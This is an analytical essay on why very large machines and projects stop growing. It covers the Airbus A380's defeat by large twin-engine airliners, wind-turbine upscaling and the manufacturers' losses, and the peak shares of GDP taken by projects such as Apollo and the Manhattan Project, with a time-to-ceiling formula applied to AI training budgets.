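The 747 had four engines because the engines available in 1970 were not powerful enough for it to use fewer. An airliner must be able to keep climbing after one engine fails, so a twin-engine aircraft must carry twice the thrust needed for that climb, while a four-engine aircraft must carry only a third more than is needed. Large twin-engine airliners therefore became possible only when very large engines were available. In a sense, the growth in unit size had moved from the aircraft to the engine. Each engine on the first 747 produced about 45,000 pounds of thrust. Each engine on the Boeing 777-300ER, which entered service in 2004, produces 115,000 pounds, so its two engines together produce more thrust than the first 747's four.

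Safety rules also had to change. From 1953, American regulators kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine, because piston engines often failed. This ruled out many direct ocean routes. As jet engines proved reliable, regulators extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, enough for most of the North Atlantic, and to 180 minutes in 1988, which opened most of the Pacific. The rules are known as ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations.

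The case for relaxing them is that two reliable engines are very unlikely to fail independently on the same flight. Suppose an engine fails once in 100,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that either engine fails is 2 × 10 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 5,000. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 33,000, so the chance of losing both is about 1 in 170 million. This chance depends on the square of the failure rate, so engines that fail ten times as often make a double failure a hundred times as likely. The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated, which is why ETOPS also covers maintenance, partly to prevent the same mistake on both engines.

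Two large engines usually cost less to buy and maintain than four smaller ones. The twin-engine 777-300ER had about as many seats as the original 747, and Boeing had delivered more than 100 before the first A380 entered service. The smaller Boeing 787 followed, with engines that used about 15% less fuel than the A380's for the same thrust. Airlines could then get long range and a low cost per seat without filling 500 seats.

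Whether the A380 cost less to fly than smaller airliners is still disputed. Alan Joyce, then head of Qantas, said it was cheaper to fly two 787s on a route than one A380. Tim Clark, the president of Emirates, calculated that an A380 with 670 seats would burn 4% less fuel per seat than a 787-9 with equally generous space. But Emirates' own two-class A380s had 617 seats. If total fuel burn stays the same, an A380 with that roomier cabin would burn 4% more fuel per seat than the 787-9. On either figure, the A380's much greater size saved little or no fuel per seat.

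### Why the A380 failed

Leahy blames the engine makers, who he says assured Airbus in 2000 that nothing much better was coming, then offered the 787's engines three years later. He believes the A380 would have been unbeatable with the right engines. Buchholz thinks Airbus should have used the wiring delay to fit new ones, but Leahy replies that this would have required another two years and a fight with manufacturers that had already invested heavily. Newer engines might also have brought reliability problems, which are especially expensive when one cancelled flight strands 500 people.

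Others point to the wing, which Airbus made large enough for a stretched version, the A380-900, with about 120 more seats. Airbus shelved that version in 2010, so every A380 carried the wing's extra weight without the extra passengers. Leahy calls this a mistake. Emirates wanted the larger version because it would have cost less per seat, while Lufthansa had thought it too big from the start.

Timing also hurt the A380. Airbus had delivered only seven when the financial crisis struck in the third quarter of 2008. Fabrice Brégier, a later Airbus chief executive, said the aircraft had come at least ten years too soon, whereas Aviation Week suggests that it came too late, after the 747's best years. SMU considers the crisis a major cause of the failure, but airlines had begun moving to large twin-engine aircraft well before 2008.

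Sales of the 747-8 suggest that new engines alone would not have saved the A380. The 747-8 was smaller and had engines of the same generation as the 787's, yet it sold far worse as a passenger aircraft. The comparison is imperfect, because its old design may also have put buyers off. The A380's engines and oversized wing added to its problems, but the main error was probably the forecast that airlines would want so many aircraft of this size. Tom Enders, the Airbus chief executive who ended the programme, reluctantly conceded that Boeing had largely been right to expect passengers to prefer direct flights to connections through hubs.

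### The largest airliners in 2026

In August 2026, 196 A380s were still in service, according to the Israeli news site ynet (Rozen, 2026). Qantas will begin retiring its ten in 2028, about four years earlier than planned, because parts are scarce and maintenance is getting more expensive. Emirates has 117, of which 86 were active in late September, and intends to keep flying them until about 2040, according to *Emirates looks at 2040 to phase out the iconic Airbus A380* (Thome, 2026).

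The largest new airliner is the twin-engine Boeing 777-9, which can seat about 425 people in two classes. Deliveries should begin in 2027, seven years late, according to aero.de's *Boeing* (2026). Emirates has ordered 270 aircraft of the 777X family, which includes the 777-9, and hopes to receive three to five in 2027 (Reuters, *Emirates hopes to get up to five Boeing 777X jets next year*, 2026). Airbus sees demand for a longer version of its twin-engine A350, but in October a manager called it "nothing more than a study" (Haynes, *Airbus eyes decisions on stretched A220 and A350 before 2030*, 2026). Twin-engine airliners are approaching the size of the later 747s, but neither manufacturer is planning to match the A380.

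Clark and Leahy both reject the idea that hubs are outdated. If an airport cannot add flights and its traffic grows by 4% a year, the average aircraft has to double in size in 18 years. This was part of Airbus's original case for the A380, and it may yet prove right at a few airports. Elsewhere, airlines have had alternatives to very large aircraft. Tokyo opened its second airport, Haneda, to more international flights, and China built new airports quickly. Even Heathrow, one of the most crowded airports in the world, handles only about 175 passengers per flight, so it could serve many more by replacing small aircraft with medium-sized ones.

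A shortage of aircraft can also revive the A380 for a while. Qatar Airways called buying the A380 its biggest mistake, then put five back into service in late 2021 when it ran short of A350s. Building new ones is much harder to justify. In November 2026 Clark said Emirates would order at least 100 of an improved A380 that burned a quarter less fuel, but Airbus says it would need 250 orders, according to Thome (2026), in *A380Neo*. Clark also says an airline needs 50 to 70 A380s to operate them profitably. At 50 to 70 each, two or three more airlines would have to order the remaining 150, and no airline except Emirates has ever had more than 24.

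## Wind turbines: the race for size and the manufacturers' losses

An airline has to find passengers for a larger aircraft, but a wind farm can sell electricity from one large turbine as easily as from several small ones. Wind turbines therefore avoided the problem that ended the A380. But larger models came out so quickly that many manufacturers lost money. In 2024 the race for size paused in Europe and the United States, while Chinese companies kept making larger turbines.

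### Why a larger turbine pays

The power of a turbine depends on how much wind passes through the circle its blades sweep:

power = ½ × air density × swept area × (wind speed)³ × share captured

The German physicist Albert Betz showed about a century ago that no rotor can capture more than 59% of the wind's energy. Good modern rotors capture 45 to 50%, so better blades could add at most 20 to 30% to a turbine's power. The area a rotor sweeps has no such limit, and it grows as the square of the rotor's diameter.

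A larger rotor also needs a taller tower, which lifts it into stronger wind. Over open land, doubling the height typically raises wind speed by about 10%. Because power depends on the cube of the speed, the wind then carries about 35% more energy. The gain is smaller at sea, where wind speed changes less with height.

Larger turbines also save the developer money on everything it pays for per turbine, such as foundations, cable connections and maintenance visits. Ashuri et al. (2016) list this saving among the main reasons for building larger turbines. Each further increase of 5 MW saves less, however. A 1,000 MW wind farm needs 200 turbines of 5 MW or 100 of 10 MW, so going from 5 to 10 MW eliminates 100 foundations. Going from 10 to 15 MW eliminates 33 more, and going from 15 to 20 MW only 17.

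### Area grows as the square, mass as the cube

If a designer enlarges a turbine in proportion, its mass grows as the cube of the diameter. Doubling the diameter gives four times the swept area but eight times the mass, so each megawatt takes twice as much material. The stress from the blades' own weight also doubles. Modern Power Systems says that by these rules the case for larger turbines is "far from obvious".

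The mass of real blades has grown more slowly than the cube of their length. A 2006 cost model from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory used an exponent of about 2.9 for its baseline blades and 2.5 for more advanced ones. The manufacturer LM Wind Power made a 61.5 m blade for 5 MW turbines that weighed about 17.7 tonnes, and later a 107 m blade that weighs about 55 tonnes. Cubic scaling from the shorter blade would have given 93 tonnes. The exponent between the two blades is about 2.05, so mass grew only slightly faster than swept area.

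Designers achieved this with thicker blade sections, which are stiffer for their weight, with carbon fibre, and with controls that turn the blades to shed load in gusts. But larger blades are also newer, so an exponent measured this way combines the effects of size and better technology, as a learning curve can. Without the improvements in technology, the exponent would have been closer to 3. Sieros et al. (2011), in *Upscaling wind turbines*, warned against assuming that larger turbines would keep making electricity cheaper.

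The developer's cost per megawatt depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose the turbine makes up 40% of the cost of an offshore project, and the foundations, cables, installation and maintenance make up 60%. Suppose also that doubling the rotor diameter quadruples the power and doubles the other costs per turbine. If the cost of the turbine rises with the cube of the diameter, each megawatt then costs 10% more. With an exponent of 2.5 it costs 13% less, and with 2.05 it costs 29% less.

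Ashuri and colleagues used computer optimisation to design conventional turbines of 5, 10 and 20 MW. They concluded that the largest was technically feasible but too expensive, mainly because of the mass of its rotor. The tower may become an even bigger problem. *Offshore Wind Turbine Tower Design and Optimization* (2025) reports that in the same three designs, the tower's share of the total mass rises with size while the blades' share falls.

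### From 0.45 MW to 15 MW

Denmark built many small turbines before building much larger ones, and opened the first offshore wind farm at Vindeby in 1991. The table shows the size of turbines in European offshore farms since then.

| Wind farm | Year | Rating | Rotor diameter | Doubling time of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vindeby, Denmark | 1991 | 0.45 MW | 35 m | – |
| Horns Rev, Denmark | 2002 | 2 MW | 80 m | 5.1 years |
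| Burbo Bank Extension, England | 2017 | 8 MW | 164 m | 7.5 years |
| He Dreiht, Germany | 2025 (first turbine) | 15 MW | 236 m | 8.8 years |

Ratings grew as the 1.84 power of the diameter, close to the square that the formula predicts. The median cost exponent that Healey collected for wind turbines, 0.91, implies that the 15 MW machine costs about 24 times as much as the 0.45 MW one at constant prices. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending on each machine accounts for 91% of the increase in rating. Developers could easily afford this because each turbine is a small part of a project's budget. He Dreiht, for example, has 64 turbines.

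The table does not show the acceleration that many people in the industry describe. The insurer GCube said in *Offshore Wind Turbine Scaling is Creating Unsustainable Market Risks* (2023) that manufacturers had gone from 8 to 18 MW in a fraction of the time they needed to go from 3 to 8 MW. But no wind farm was using an 18 MW turbine in 2023. Manufacturers were announcing larger models much faster than developers were installing them, which suggests that the race was mainly in product development.

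### The losses

In June 2023 Siemens Energy, the German owner of the turbine maker Siemens Gamesa, withdrew its profit forecast after a "substantial increase in failure rates" of turbine components (Siemens Energy, 2023). The worst faults were in the rotor blades and main bearings of two onshore platforms, the 4.X and 5.X. Siemens Gamesa had introduced both within two years, a cycle that industry experts told Insurance Journal was too short.

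That August the company set aside €1.6 billion for repairs. Siemens Energy's *Onshore quality* explains that only some turbines on the two platforms had the faulty parts, and that owners could keep running them until engineers fixed them during normal servicing. The company also took a €600 million charge for offshore turbines, partly because it could no longer make a profit on projects it had already agreed to deliver. It expected the whole group to lose about €4.5 billion that year. In November the German government backed €7.5 billion of guarantees so that Siemens Energy could keep taking large orders.

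Other manufacturers lost money too. General Electric's renewable energy division, which also made hydroelectric and grid equipment, lost $2.24 billion in 2022 and partly blamed repairs to its turbines. Vestas, the Danish market leader, reported an operating loss of about €1.15 billion before special items, or 8% of revenue. Together with Siemens Gamesa and the smaller German company Nordex, the two companies lost more than €5 billion on sales of more than €41 billion, or about 12% of sales.

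### What GCube's claims data can show

GCube's report, which drew on ten years of insurance claims, found that components in offshore turbines of 8 MW and above failed within two years of operation, compared with about five years for turbines of 4 to 8 MW. Utility Week describes these figures as averages. The average offshore loss rose from £1 million in 2012 to more than £7 million in 2021, and 55% of claims came from component failures in the larger machines during construction.

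The two-year figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because farms with 8 MW turbines began opening only around 2017 and these machines had not had time to fail late. Suppose large and small turbines are equally reliable and fail at a constant rate. If an insurer watches the large ones for four years and the small ones for ten, the average recorded failure comes after about two years for the large turbines and five for the small. GCube's result could therefore appear even if size made no difference. Ruling this out requires comparing failures per turbine at the same age, which GCube's public summary does not do.

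The 55% figure has a similar weakness, because most construction claims will involve large turbines if most of the turbines under construction are large. The data also cover few designs. Heins writes in *How Big Is Too Big for an Offshore Wind Turbine?* that GE had no turbines of 8 MW or more in commercial operation when the report came out. Among the big Western manufacturers, the finding therefore applies only to Vestas and Siemens Gamesa, and a fault in one model could affect the average considerably. GCube, which was urging insurers to demand larger deductibles, also had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

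Claims data are better at showing what a failure costs. New European offshore turbines roughly doubled in rating between 2012 and 2021, which alone might have doubled the average loss, but the loss rose sevenfold. Size may indirectly explain part of the remaining increase. Modern Power Systems' *Why bigger is not always better* reports that repairs to large turbines take significantly longer because few ships can handle the parts. It also notes that some manufacturers offered up to 20 varieties of turbine, each with its own components, which made spares harder to supply.

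### Size, inflation and haste

Inflation could have caused losses on this scale without any faulty turbines. Manufacturers often agree a price years before delivery. Suppose a company expects a 5% profit margin and spends 60% of the price on materials and parts. If those costs rise by 25% before delivery, the company loses 10% of the price, whatever the size of the turbine.

Wind farm owners, meanwhile, earned an operating margin of 15% in 2022, Insurance Journal reported. This suggests that large turbines were worth more than their makers charged. The four manufacturers could have broken even on their 2022 sales by charging about 12% more, though some customers might then have bought fewer turbines.

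Short development cycles are a better explanation for the cracked blades and worn bearings than absolute size, and inflation does not explain them. As with the American turbine-generators of the 1960s, manufacturers sold new designs before they had learned from the previous ones. A source at a large Chinese manufacturer described the same problem there, with customers signing orders before the type tests were finished. Size is a weaker explanation because Siemens Gamesa's faulty onshore models were rated at roughly 4 to 7 MW, and the company had already been selling 8 MW offshore turbines. People familiar with the company also blamed a botched merger that had encouraged employees to cut corners.

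Short product cycles are expensive even when the turbines don't break. Suppose a manufacturer spends €600 million designing and testing a new 10 MW model and preparing factories to build it, then sells each turbine for €10 million. If it sells 600, development accounts for 10% of the price. If a larger rival makes the model obsolete after 200 sales, development accounts for 30%. Each manufacturer still has a reason to release a larger model first, because otherwise it may lose orders to a competitor. GE responded to its losses by planning to cut its range of rotors from 15 to four and its range of towers from 40 to nine.

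### The pause in Europe and the United States

GE announced a 17 to 18 MW turbine in March 2023. Its successor company, GE Vernova, abandoned the design in 2024 to focus on a 15.5 to 16.5 MW model. In April 2024, New York cancelled contracts it had provisionally awarded to three offshore wind projects, citing the decision. *How the death of a mega-turbine rattled US offshore wind* (Storrow and Richards, 2024) reports that the state lost almost half of the 9,000 MW it wanted by 2035.

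The three projects, Attentive Energy One, Community Offshore Wind and Excelsior Wind, had a combined capacity of about 4,000 MW. They would have needed about 224 turbines at 18 MW each, but about 260 at 15.5 MW, and so about 36 more foundations. The developers had based their bids on the 18 MW turbine, which had been designed but not built, and the price they had bid no longer covered the cost of a wind farm with the smaller turbines.

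In July 2024 a 107 m blade broke on one of GE Vernova's smaller 13 MW turbines at Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, and pieces washed up on Nantucket's beaches. The company blamed poor bonding at a Canadian factory rather than the design, but a manufacturer has little reason to start on a longer blade while it is still learning to make the current one reliably.

Vestas has kept its largest model at 15 MW. It put up a prototype in December 2022 but did not install the first one in an offshore farm until April 2025. Vestas still won more offshore orders than any other manufacturer in 2025, with 19% of the 13.6 GW that developers awarded worldwide, according to the *Global Offshore Wind Report 2025* (2026) from WFO, an industry association. The consultancy Roland Berger's *Standard beats size in Europe's offshore wind* (2024) had recommended this approach, arguing that larger turbines bring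 diminishing returns and that Europe should settle on a standard size.

### Turbines above 20 MW

Some manufacturers kept building larger turbines, so the pause did not mark the limit of what engineers could build. In September 2025 the Chinese company Dongfang Electric finished installing a 26 MW turbine with a 310 m rotor at a coastal test base in Shandong and connected it to the grid. Its swept area and power rating are both 73% greater than those of Vestas's 15 MW turbine. The same year, Siemens Gamesa put up a 21.5 MW prototype with a 276 m rotor in Denmark, in a test project that received €30 million from the European Union.

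Both machines are larger than the 20 MW that European researchers considered feasible around 2011. According to Windtech International's *New research shows 20MW wind turbines are feasible*, those researchers thought a 20 MW turbine would need a new, specially tailored design. The prototypes show that turbines this large can be built, but not that they make electricity more cheaply than a 15 MW machine, which Ashuri and colleagues doubted.

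Ming Yang, another Chinese manufacturer, has announced a 50 MW floating platform that would carry two 25 MW turbines on a V-shaped tower. offshoreWIND.biz's *Offshore Wind Turbines in 2025* lists each rotor's diameter as 290 m. Together they would sweep the same area as a single 410 m rotor, which would weigh 41% more than the pair under the cube law. Using several smaller rotors therefore saves rotor weight, though the platform and tower have to support them all. Ming Yang launched a 16.6 MW platform of the same type in 2024, but the 50 MW version is still a plan.

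Turbines in commercial wind farms are smaller than the 26 MW model. At the end of 2025, the largest in WFO's list of farms under construction were 18 MW in China and 15 MW in Europe and the United States. The Chinese turbines, also made by Dongfang, include 39 for a single farm off Fujian. If the 26 MW model took as long as Vestas's 15 MW turbine to go from prototype to offshore farm, it would reach one in early 2028. Some models, such as GE's 18 MW design, never reach a commercial farm.

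Even in China, most developers do not buy the largest turbines available. Of the 15 Chinese farms that WFO lists as starting operation in 2025, 11 used turbines of 8 or 8.5 MW. But the average is rising along with the record. Turbines averaged 9.6 MW in the farms that opened worldwide that year and 12.2 MW in those under construction, about two-thirds of the capacity of the largest. The gap between average and largest is far narrower than it was for tankers in the 1970s. By Wilson's test, this suggests that wind developers' needs are fairly uniform, so a larger turbine that worked well and cost less per megawatt would probably sell.

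Transport limits turbine size more tightly on land. In 2017 the consultant Philip Totaro predicted that offshore turbines of 12 to 15 MW would be fairly common within ten years, but doubted that onshore ones would approach 10 MW. He was about right on offshore turbines. Fraunhofer IWES, a German research institute, gives 4 to 6 MW as the standard range for onshore turbines in Europe. Chinese companies have put up much larger onshore turbines since 2017, including a 15 MW prototype from Sany, so Totaro's onshore forecast has held better in Europe than in China.

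### Profits in late 2026

Siemens Gamesa's operating business earned €8 million in the financial year that ended in September 2026, after losing €1,364 million the year before. Enpresa Bidea's *Sei urtez galerak izan ondoren, Siemens Gamesak irabaziak izan ditu* (2026) reports that this ended six years of losses and that good offshore results were a major reason. The profit is only 0.1% of revenue and excludes special items. Including them, the business made a small loss, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro*. The result roughly matches Siemens Energy's 2023 expectation that the division would break even in 2026.

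Vestas is doing better. Its operating profit was €483 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 8.5% of revenue, and it expects a margin of 7.5 to 8.5% for the full year. B.T.'s *Salget af havvindmøller driver væksten hos Vestas* (2026) reports that sales of offshore turbines rose markedly while onshore sales fell. Trend's *Kosten bei Offshore-Projekt bremsen Vestas aus* (2026) reports that higher costs at a European offshore project kept profit below analysts' forecasts, and that new orders fell 27% to 3,377 MW. GE Vernova has recovered more slowly. Its wind business was still a problem in July, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova enttäuscht trotz Zuwächsen* (2026), though its orders and margins had improved by October.

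Governments are also paying more to keep offshore wind growing. Denmark and the Netherlands received no bids in recent auctions that offered no subsidy, and both have returned to subsidies. Partway through its latest auction, Britain doubled the budget to nearly £1.8 billion a year, and it secured 8.4 GW. Higher subsidies make it easier for developers to pay the prices that turbine manufacturers need.

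Vestas and Siemens Gamesa are now profitable or nearly so while delivering turbines of 14 and 15 MW, almost twice the size at which GCube saw trouble begin. That is hard to explain if size itself caused the losses. But the recovery came after Western manufacturers had started introducing new models more slowly and raised their prices, so it does not show that they could have kept up the earlier pace.

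## How large a share of national income the biggest projects have taken

None of the machines described so far took more than a tiny share of a country's income. The A380 cost about $30 billion over roughly a decade, or about 0.02% of the European Union's output each year, and a single tanker or wind turbine costs far less. These machines stopped growing for other reasons, but a budget that keeps growing faster than the economy must eventually be limited by national income.

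A country can spend on a project only what it produces, plus whatever it can borrow abroad or draw from savings. It also has to feed, house and defend its people, so the real limit must be well below 100% of national income. If we assume a ceiling below that, we can calculate when a growing project would reach it.

### How long a project takes to reach a ceiling

Suppose a project's budget grows by a factor g each year and national income grows by a factor h. The project's share of income then grows by a factor g ÷ h each year. If the share starts at s, then after t years it is:

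share = s × (g ÷ h)^t

To find when the share reaches a ceiling c, we replace the left-hand side with c and take logarithms:

years to ceiling = ln(c ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

The growth factors must either both include inflation or both exclude it.

If a project costs $1 billion in a $30 trillion economy, a ceiling of 1% of national income is $300 billion, or 300 times the present budget, and ln 300 is 5.70. If the economy grows 4% a year, h is 1.04. If budgets double every seven years, g is 1.104 and ln(g ÷ h) is 0.0598, so they reach the ceiling in about 95 years. If they grow 3.5-fold a year, as AI training costs have, ln(g ÷ h) is 1.21 and they reach it in 4.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings.

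| Ceiling (share of income) | Budget doubles every seven years | Budget grows 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.4% | 80 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 95 years | 4.7 years |
| 7% | 128 years | 6.3 years |

The ceiling hardly matters for the slow budget, because the project would take 95 years to reach a cost of almost $13 trillion and something else would surely have stopped it by then. The ceiling matters a great deal for the fast budget, but its exact level matters little, because two forecasters who disagree 70-fold about the ceiling would differ by only three and a half years about when the budget would reach it.

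The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate until the ceiling, but growth in real projects rarely does. According to Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?*, spending on the Apollo Moon programme rose from $0.30 billion in financial year 1961 to $3.17 billion in 1964, or about 2.2-fold a year on average. One more year at that rate would have taken annual spending to about 1% of American GDP. Instead, it stayed between $3.0 billion and $3.4 billion until 1968.

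### The largest single projects

The next table compares seven large projects. It gives costs without adjusting for inflation and divides each year's spending by that year's GDP, so the comparison doesn't depend on a price index. The total for the International Space Station covers only American spending up to 2013, including shuttle flights. For ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, the total covers all members, but the yearly cost and share of GDP are for the European Union alone.

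| Project | Total cost | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | $3.4 billion (peak, 1967) | 0.5% (peak, 1964) |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | $0.94 billion (peak, 1944) | 0.4% |
| US Interstate highways, 1956–91 | $129 billion | about $3 billion (mid-1960s) | about 0.4% |
| Panama Canal, 1904–14 | $375 million | $50 million (1904) | about 0.2% |
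| International Space Station | $75 billion | about $3 billion (typical) | about 0.03% |
| Superconducting Super Collider, as planned in 1993 | $11 billion | about $1 billion (average) | about 0.02% |
| ITER | about €25 billion | €0.8 billion (average, 2021–27) | about 0.005% |

The Manhattan Project figures come from monthly accounts in the US Atomic Energy Commission's official history, which a reader posted under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013). *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier 2019) reconstructs the Apollo figures from every budget that NASA submitted to Congress from 1961 to 1974. The Apollo figures count contracts signed in each year, which usually come before the payments. Apollo's share of national income peaked three years before its spending did because the economy was growing quickly.

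The other five rows are rougher estimates based on official totals and budgets. The last three use a typical or average year, so their true peaks are higher. The canal's most expensive year came before most of the digging, when the United States paid $40 million to the French company that had failed to build it and $10 million to Panama. The canal took about 0.1% of GDP in the main construction years.

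### Why published shares differ

Other published figures for these projects are up to five times as high. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives 0.4%. The higher figure seems to divide the whole project's cost by one year's income, while the lower one uses only the peak year's spending. Carey's ceiling of 1% for one AI experiment, which Carey compared to the Manhattan Project, is close to that project's share only under the first method. Using a ceiling of 1% instead of 0.4% delays the date a budget reaches it by nine months if the budget grows 3.5-fold a year, and by 15 years if it doubles every seven years.

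The Congressional Research Service names 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which must be a mistake. The monthly accounts show spending of $281 million in 1946, or about 0.1% of GDP, compared with $939 million in 1944.

Estimates of Apollo's share depend on whether they count all of NASA or only Apollo. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives about 0.8% of GDP for the programme's peak, but that is NASA's whole budget. CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports that NASA took roughly 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, while the Congressional Research Service gives 2.2% for Apollo alone. Tunguz's figure of 2.0% of GDP for the Interstates in 1964 looks far too high for the same reason. It implies spending of nearly $14 billion that year, which is close to what all levels of American government spent on every kind of road.

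Even Apollo's total is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service uses $19.4 billion, but Dreier warns against the data behind that figure because they leave out nearly $1 billion of direct costs and all the indirect ones, such as building the space centres and paying NASA's own staff. These omissions matter less for the peak share, since spending in 1966 was $3.0 billion in one series and $3.3 billion in the other.

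Estimates also differ because they use different price indexes. The Congressional Research Service converts the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gets almost the same number in 1996 dollars, although it counts only the $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945 and prices rose considerably between 1996 and 2008. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, converts that $1.9 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars, using a labour cost index because most of the work was construction.

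The Manhattan Project's spending in 1944 would be roughly $15 billion in today's prices. The same share of today's economy is about $122 billion, according to Berg and Ho. The inflation-adjusted figure is better for judging what the project bought, and the figure based on share of the economy is better for judging how large a burden it was on the country.

The share also depends on what counts as one project. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work. Its largest plant, K-25, separated uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, and cost $512 million, about a quarter of the total. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, accounted for only 4%. A comparison with the largest accelerator or the largest ship should arguably use K-25, which cost well under 0.2% of GDP a year.

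### Investment waves

Some kinds of investment have taken a much larger share of national income. British railway companies spent about £44 million in 1847, roughly 7% of national income and probably about half of all the country's investment. Tunguz gives 6.0% of GDP for American railroads in 1870 and 1.2% for American telecoms in 2000. These two percentages are approximate, given the problems with his other figures, but railways clearly took a far larger share than any single project in the table.

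They could do so because nobody had to pay for or approve the whole network. Parliament authorised more than 250 new railway companies in 1846 alone. Each raised money for its own line, which could start earning fares even if another line failed. A single line took a much smaller share of national income. The Great Western Railway's route from London to Bristol, finished in 1841, cost about £6.5 million over six years, or roughly 0.2% of national income a year.

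Telecom investment was also split among many companies and projects. WorldCom, one of the largest American telephone companies, invested about $11 billion in 2000, about 0.1% of GDP and a tenth of the telecom investment boom. It spread that money across many separate cables and networks.

The ceiling for a single project inside a wave is therefore the product of two shares:

project's share of income = wave's share of income × project's share of the wave

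If an investment wave can take 5% of national income and its largest project can take a tenth of the wave, the project's ceiling is 0.5% of national income. A forecaster who puts the railways' 7% into the time-to-ceiling formula for a single project is assuming that one project can take up an entire wave. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% is the share of a single project, so it doesn't show how much an industry with hundreds of investors can spend. A project can grow faster than its wave for a while by taking a larger share of it, but only until that share reaches its limit.

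The Interstate highways fall between the two. The federal government planned them as one system and paid about 90% of the cost, but each stretch was useful as soon as it opened. Drivers supplied most of the federal money through fuel taxes, so revenue grew with traffic.

### War and rivalry

A fixed ceiling on the share of national income would have to apply whatever a government was trying to achieve. The United States has spent very different shares of its income on its two programmes to put people on the Moon. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, reports that NASA has spent about $6 billion a year on Artemis, its current Moon programme, since 2017. That is about 0.02% of GDP, a twentieth or less of Apollo's share at its peak. Some of the gap exists because Artemis can use technology and launch companies that Apollo's engineers did not have. The country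 is also much richer now, and in the 1960s it was racing the Soviet Union.

Federal spending on energy technology peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service, even though President Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the moral equivalent of war. The agency argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each turned a perceived threat into one concrete goal, and that the government itself was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell commercially.

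War made an even bigger difference to what governments would tolerate. The first official estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* explains that secrecy helped to hide the overruns. The early money came from President Roosevelt's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked about the project. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding. By contrast, Congress publicly cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after its cost estimate had less than tripled.

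The government also spent most when success was still in doubt. According to a Department of Energy history, spending reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, when K-25 still lacked suitable barriers and the other main uranium plant had recurring operating problems. Spending peaked in August 1944 at an annual rate of about 0.6% of GDP. Even so, by Brookings' figures, the bombs accounted for only about 0.6% of the cost of the war and cost less than a third as much as American tanks.

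The Soviet Union seems to have made a similar effort. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on its bomb, out of a population of 170 million, and calculates that about half a million worked on the American bomb. In both countries that was between 0.3% and 0.4% of the population. The similar shares probably reflect what it took to build a bomb quickly, not the most that either country would have committed.

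### Why Apollo's budget fell before the landing

Apollo looks like better evidence for a ceiling, because its funding fell before anyone reached the Moon. NASA's total appropriation peaked at $5.25 billion in the 1965 financial year, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions. Spending on Apollo itself fell by 27% between 1967 and 1969, the year of the first landing. By then it was down to about 0.25% of GDP.

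Much of this fall was normal, because a development programme costs most while engineers are designing and testing, and less once they are mainly building and flying. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* concludes that Apollo had the money it needed when it needed it, which suggests that Congress had not hit a limit on what it would pay for a Moon landing.

By 1967 the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money, and President Johnson warned that the federal deficit might reach $29 billion instead of $8.1 billion. That year Congress cut NASA's request for Apollo by only 2%, but it cut the programme meant to follow Apollo by 31% and eliminated Voyager, a planned series of planetary missions. After the first landings NASA also cancelled the last three planned Moon missions. Congress protected a project that was close to its goal but refused to keep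 spending at the same rate on new ones. That refusal is the more relevant limit for a technology that improves through a series of ever-larger projects.

### What limits private projects

A company has no claim on national income, so it can spend only what it earns and what investors will lend it or pay for its shares, and those investors will want to be repaid. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 8% to build something that lasts ten years. To repay the debt over that time, it must earn about $15 billion a year after running costs. If the asset wears out or becomes obsolete in five years, it must earn about $25 billion a year. The limit on its spending depends on customers, interest rates and how long the asset lasts, and it can be far below any plausible national ceiling.

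Investors can also overestimate revenue, and spending then goes well past what the projects can repay before dropping sharply. Buyers of British railway shares typically paid a small deposit and owed the rest as construction went on. When credit tightened in 1847, many struggled to pay, and by 1850 railway investment was less than half its peak. American telecom investment roughly halved within three years of 2000, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income and telecom investment at about 1.2%, so the two booms did not end at a common share of income.

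### Whether any fixed percentage fits

Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Interstates all peaked at 0.4 to 0.5% of American GDP, but this is weak evidence that the economy sets a ceiling there. Three projects from one country are a small sample, and none of them stopped growing because the government refused to pay more. The Super Collider, the only project in the table that a legislature cancelled, took about a twentieth of their share, so staying far below the supposed ceiling did not protect it.

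Smaller economies have spent a larger share of national income on a single project. Egypt's Aswan High Dam cost about $1 billion over ten years in the 1960s, when the country's GDP was around $5 billion. That is about 2% of national income a year, several times the American record, though the Soviet Union lent part of the money. A dam costs much the same in any country, so a large one can take a bigger share of a small economy.

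The United States government has paid 0.4 to 0.5% of GDP in a single year for one urgent project, and nothing in the record shows that it would have refused to pay twice as much. The evidence doesn't support 1%, or any other fixed percentage, as a general limit. For a privately funded project, historical shares of GDP are a poor guide, and a forecaster would do better to start from the revenue its investors expect.

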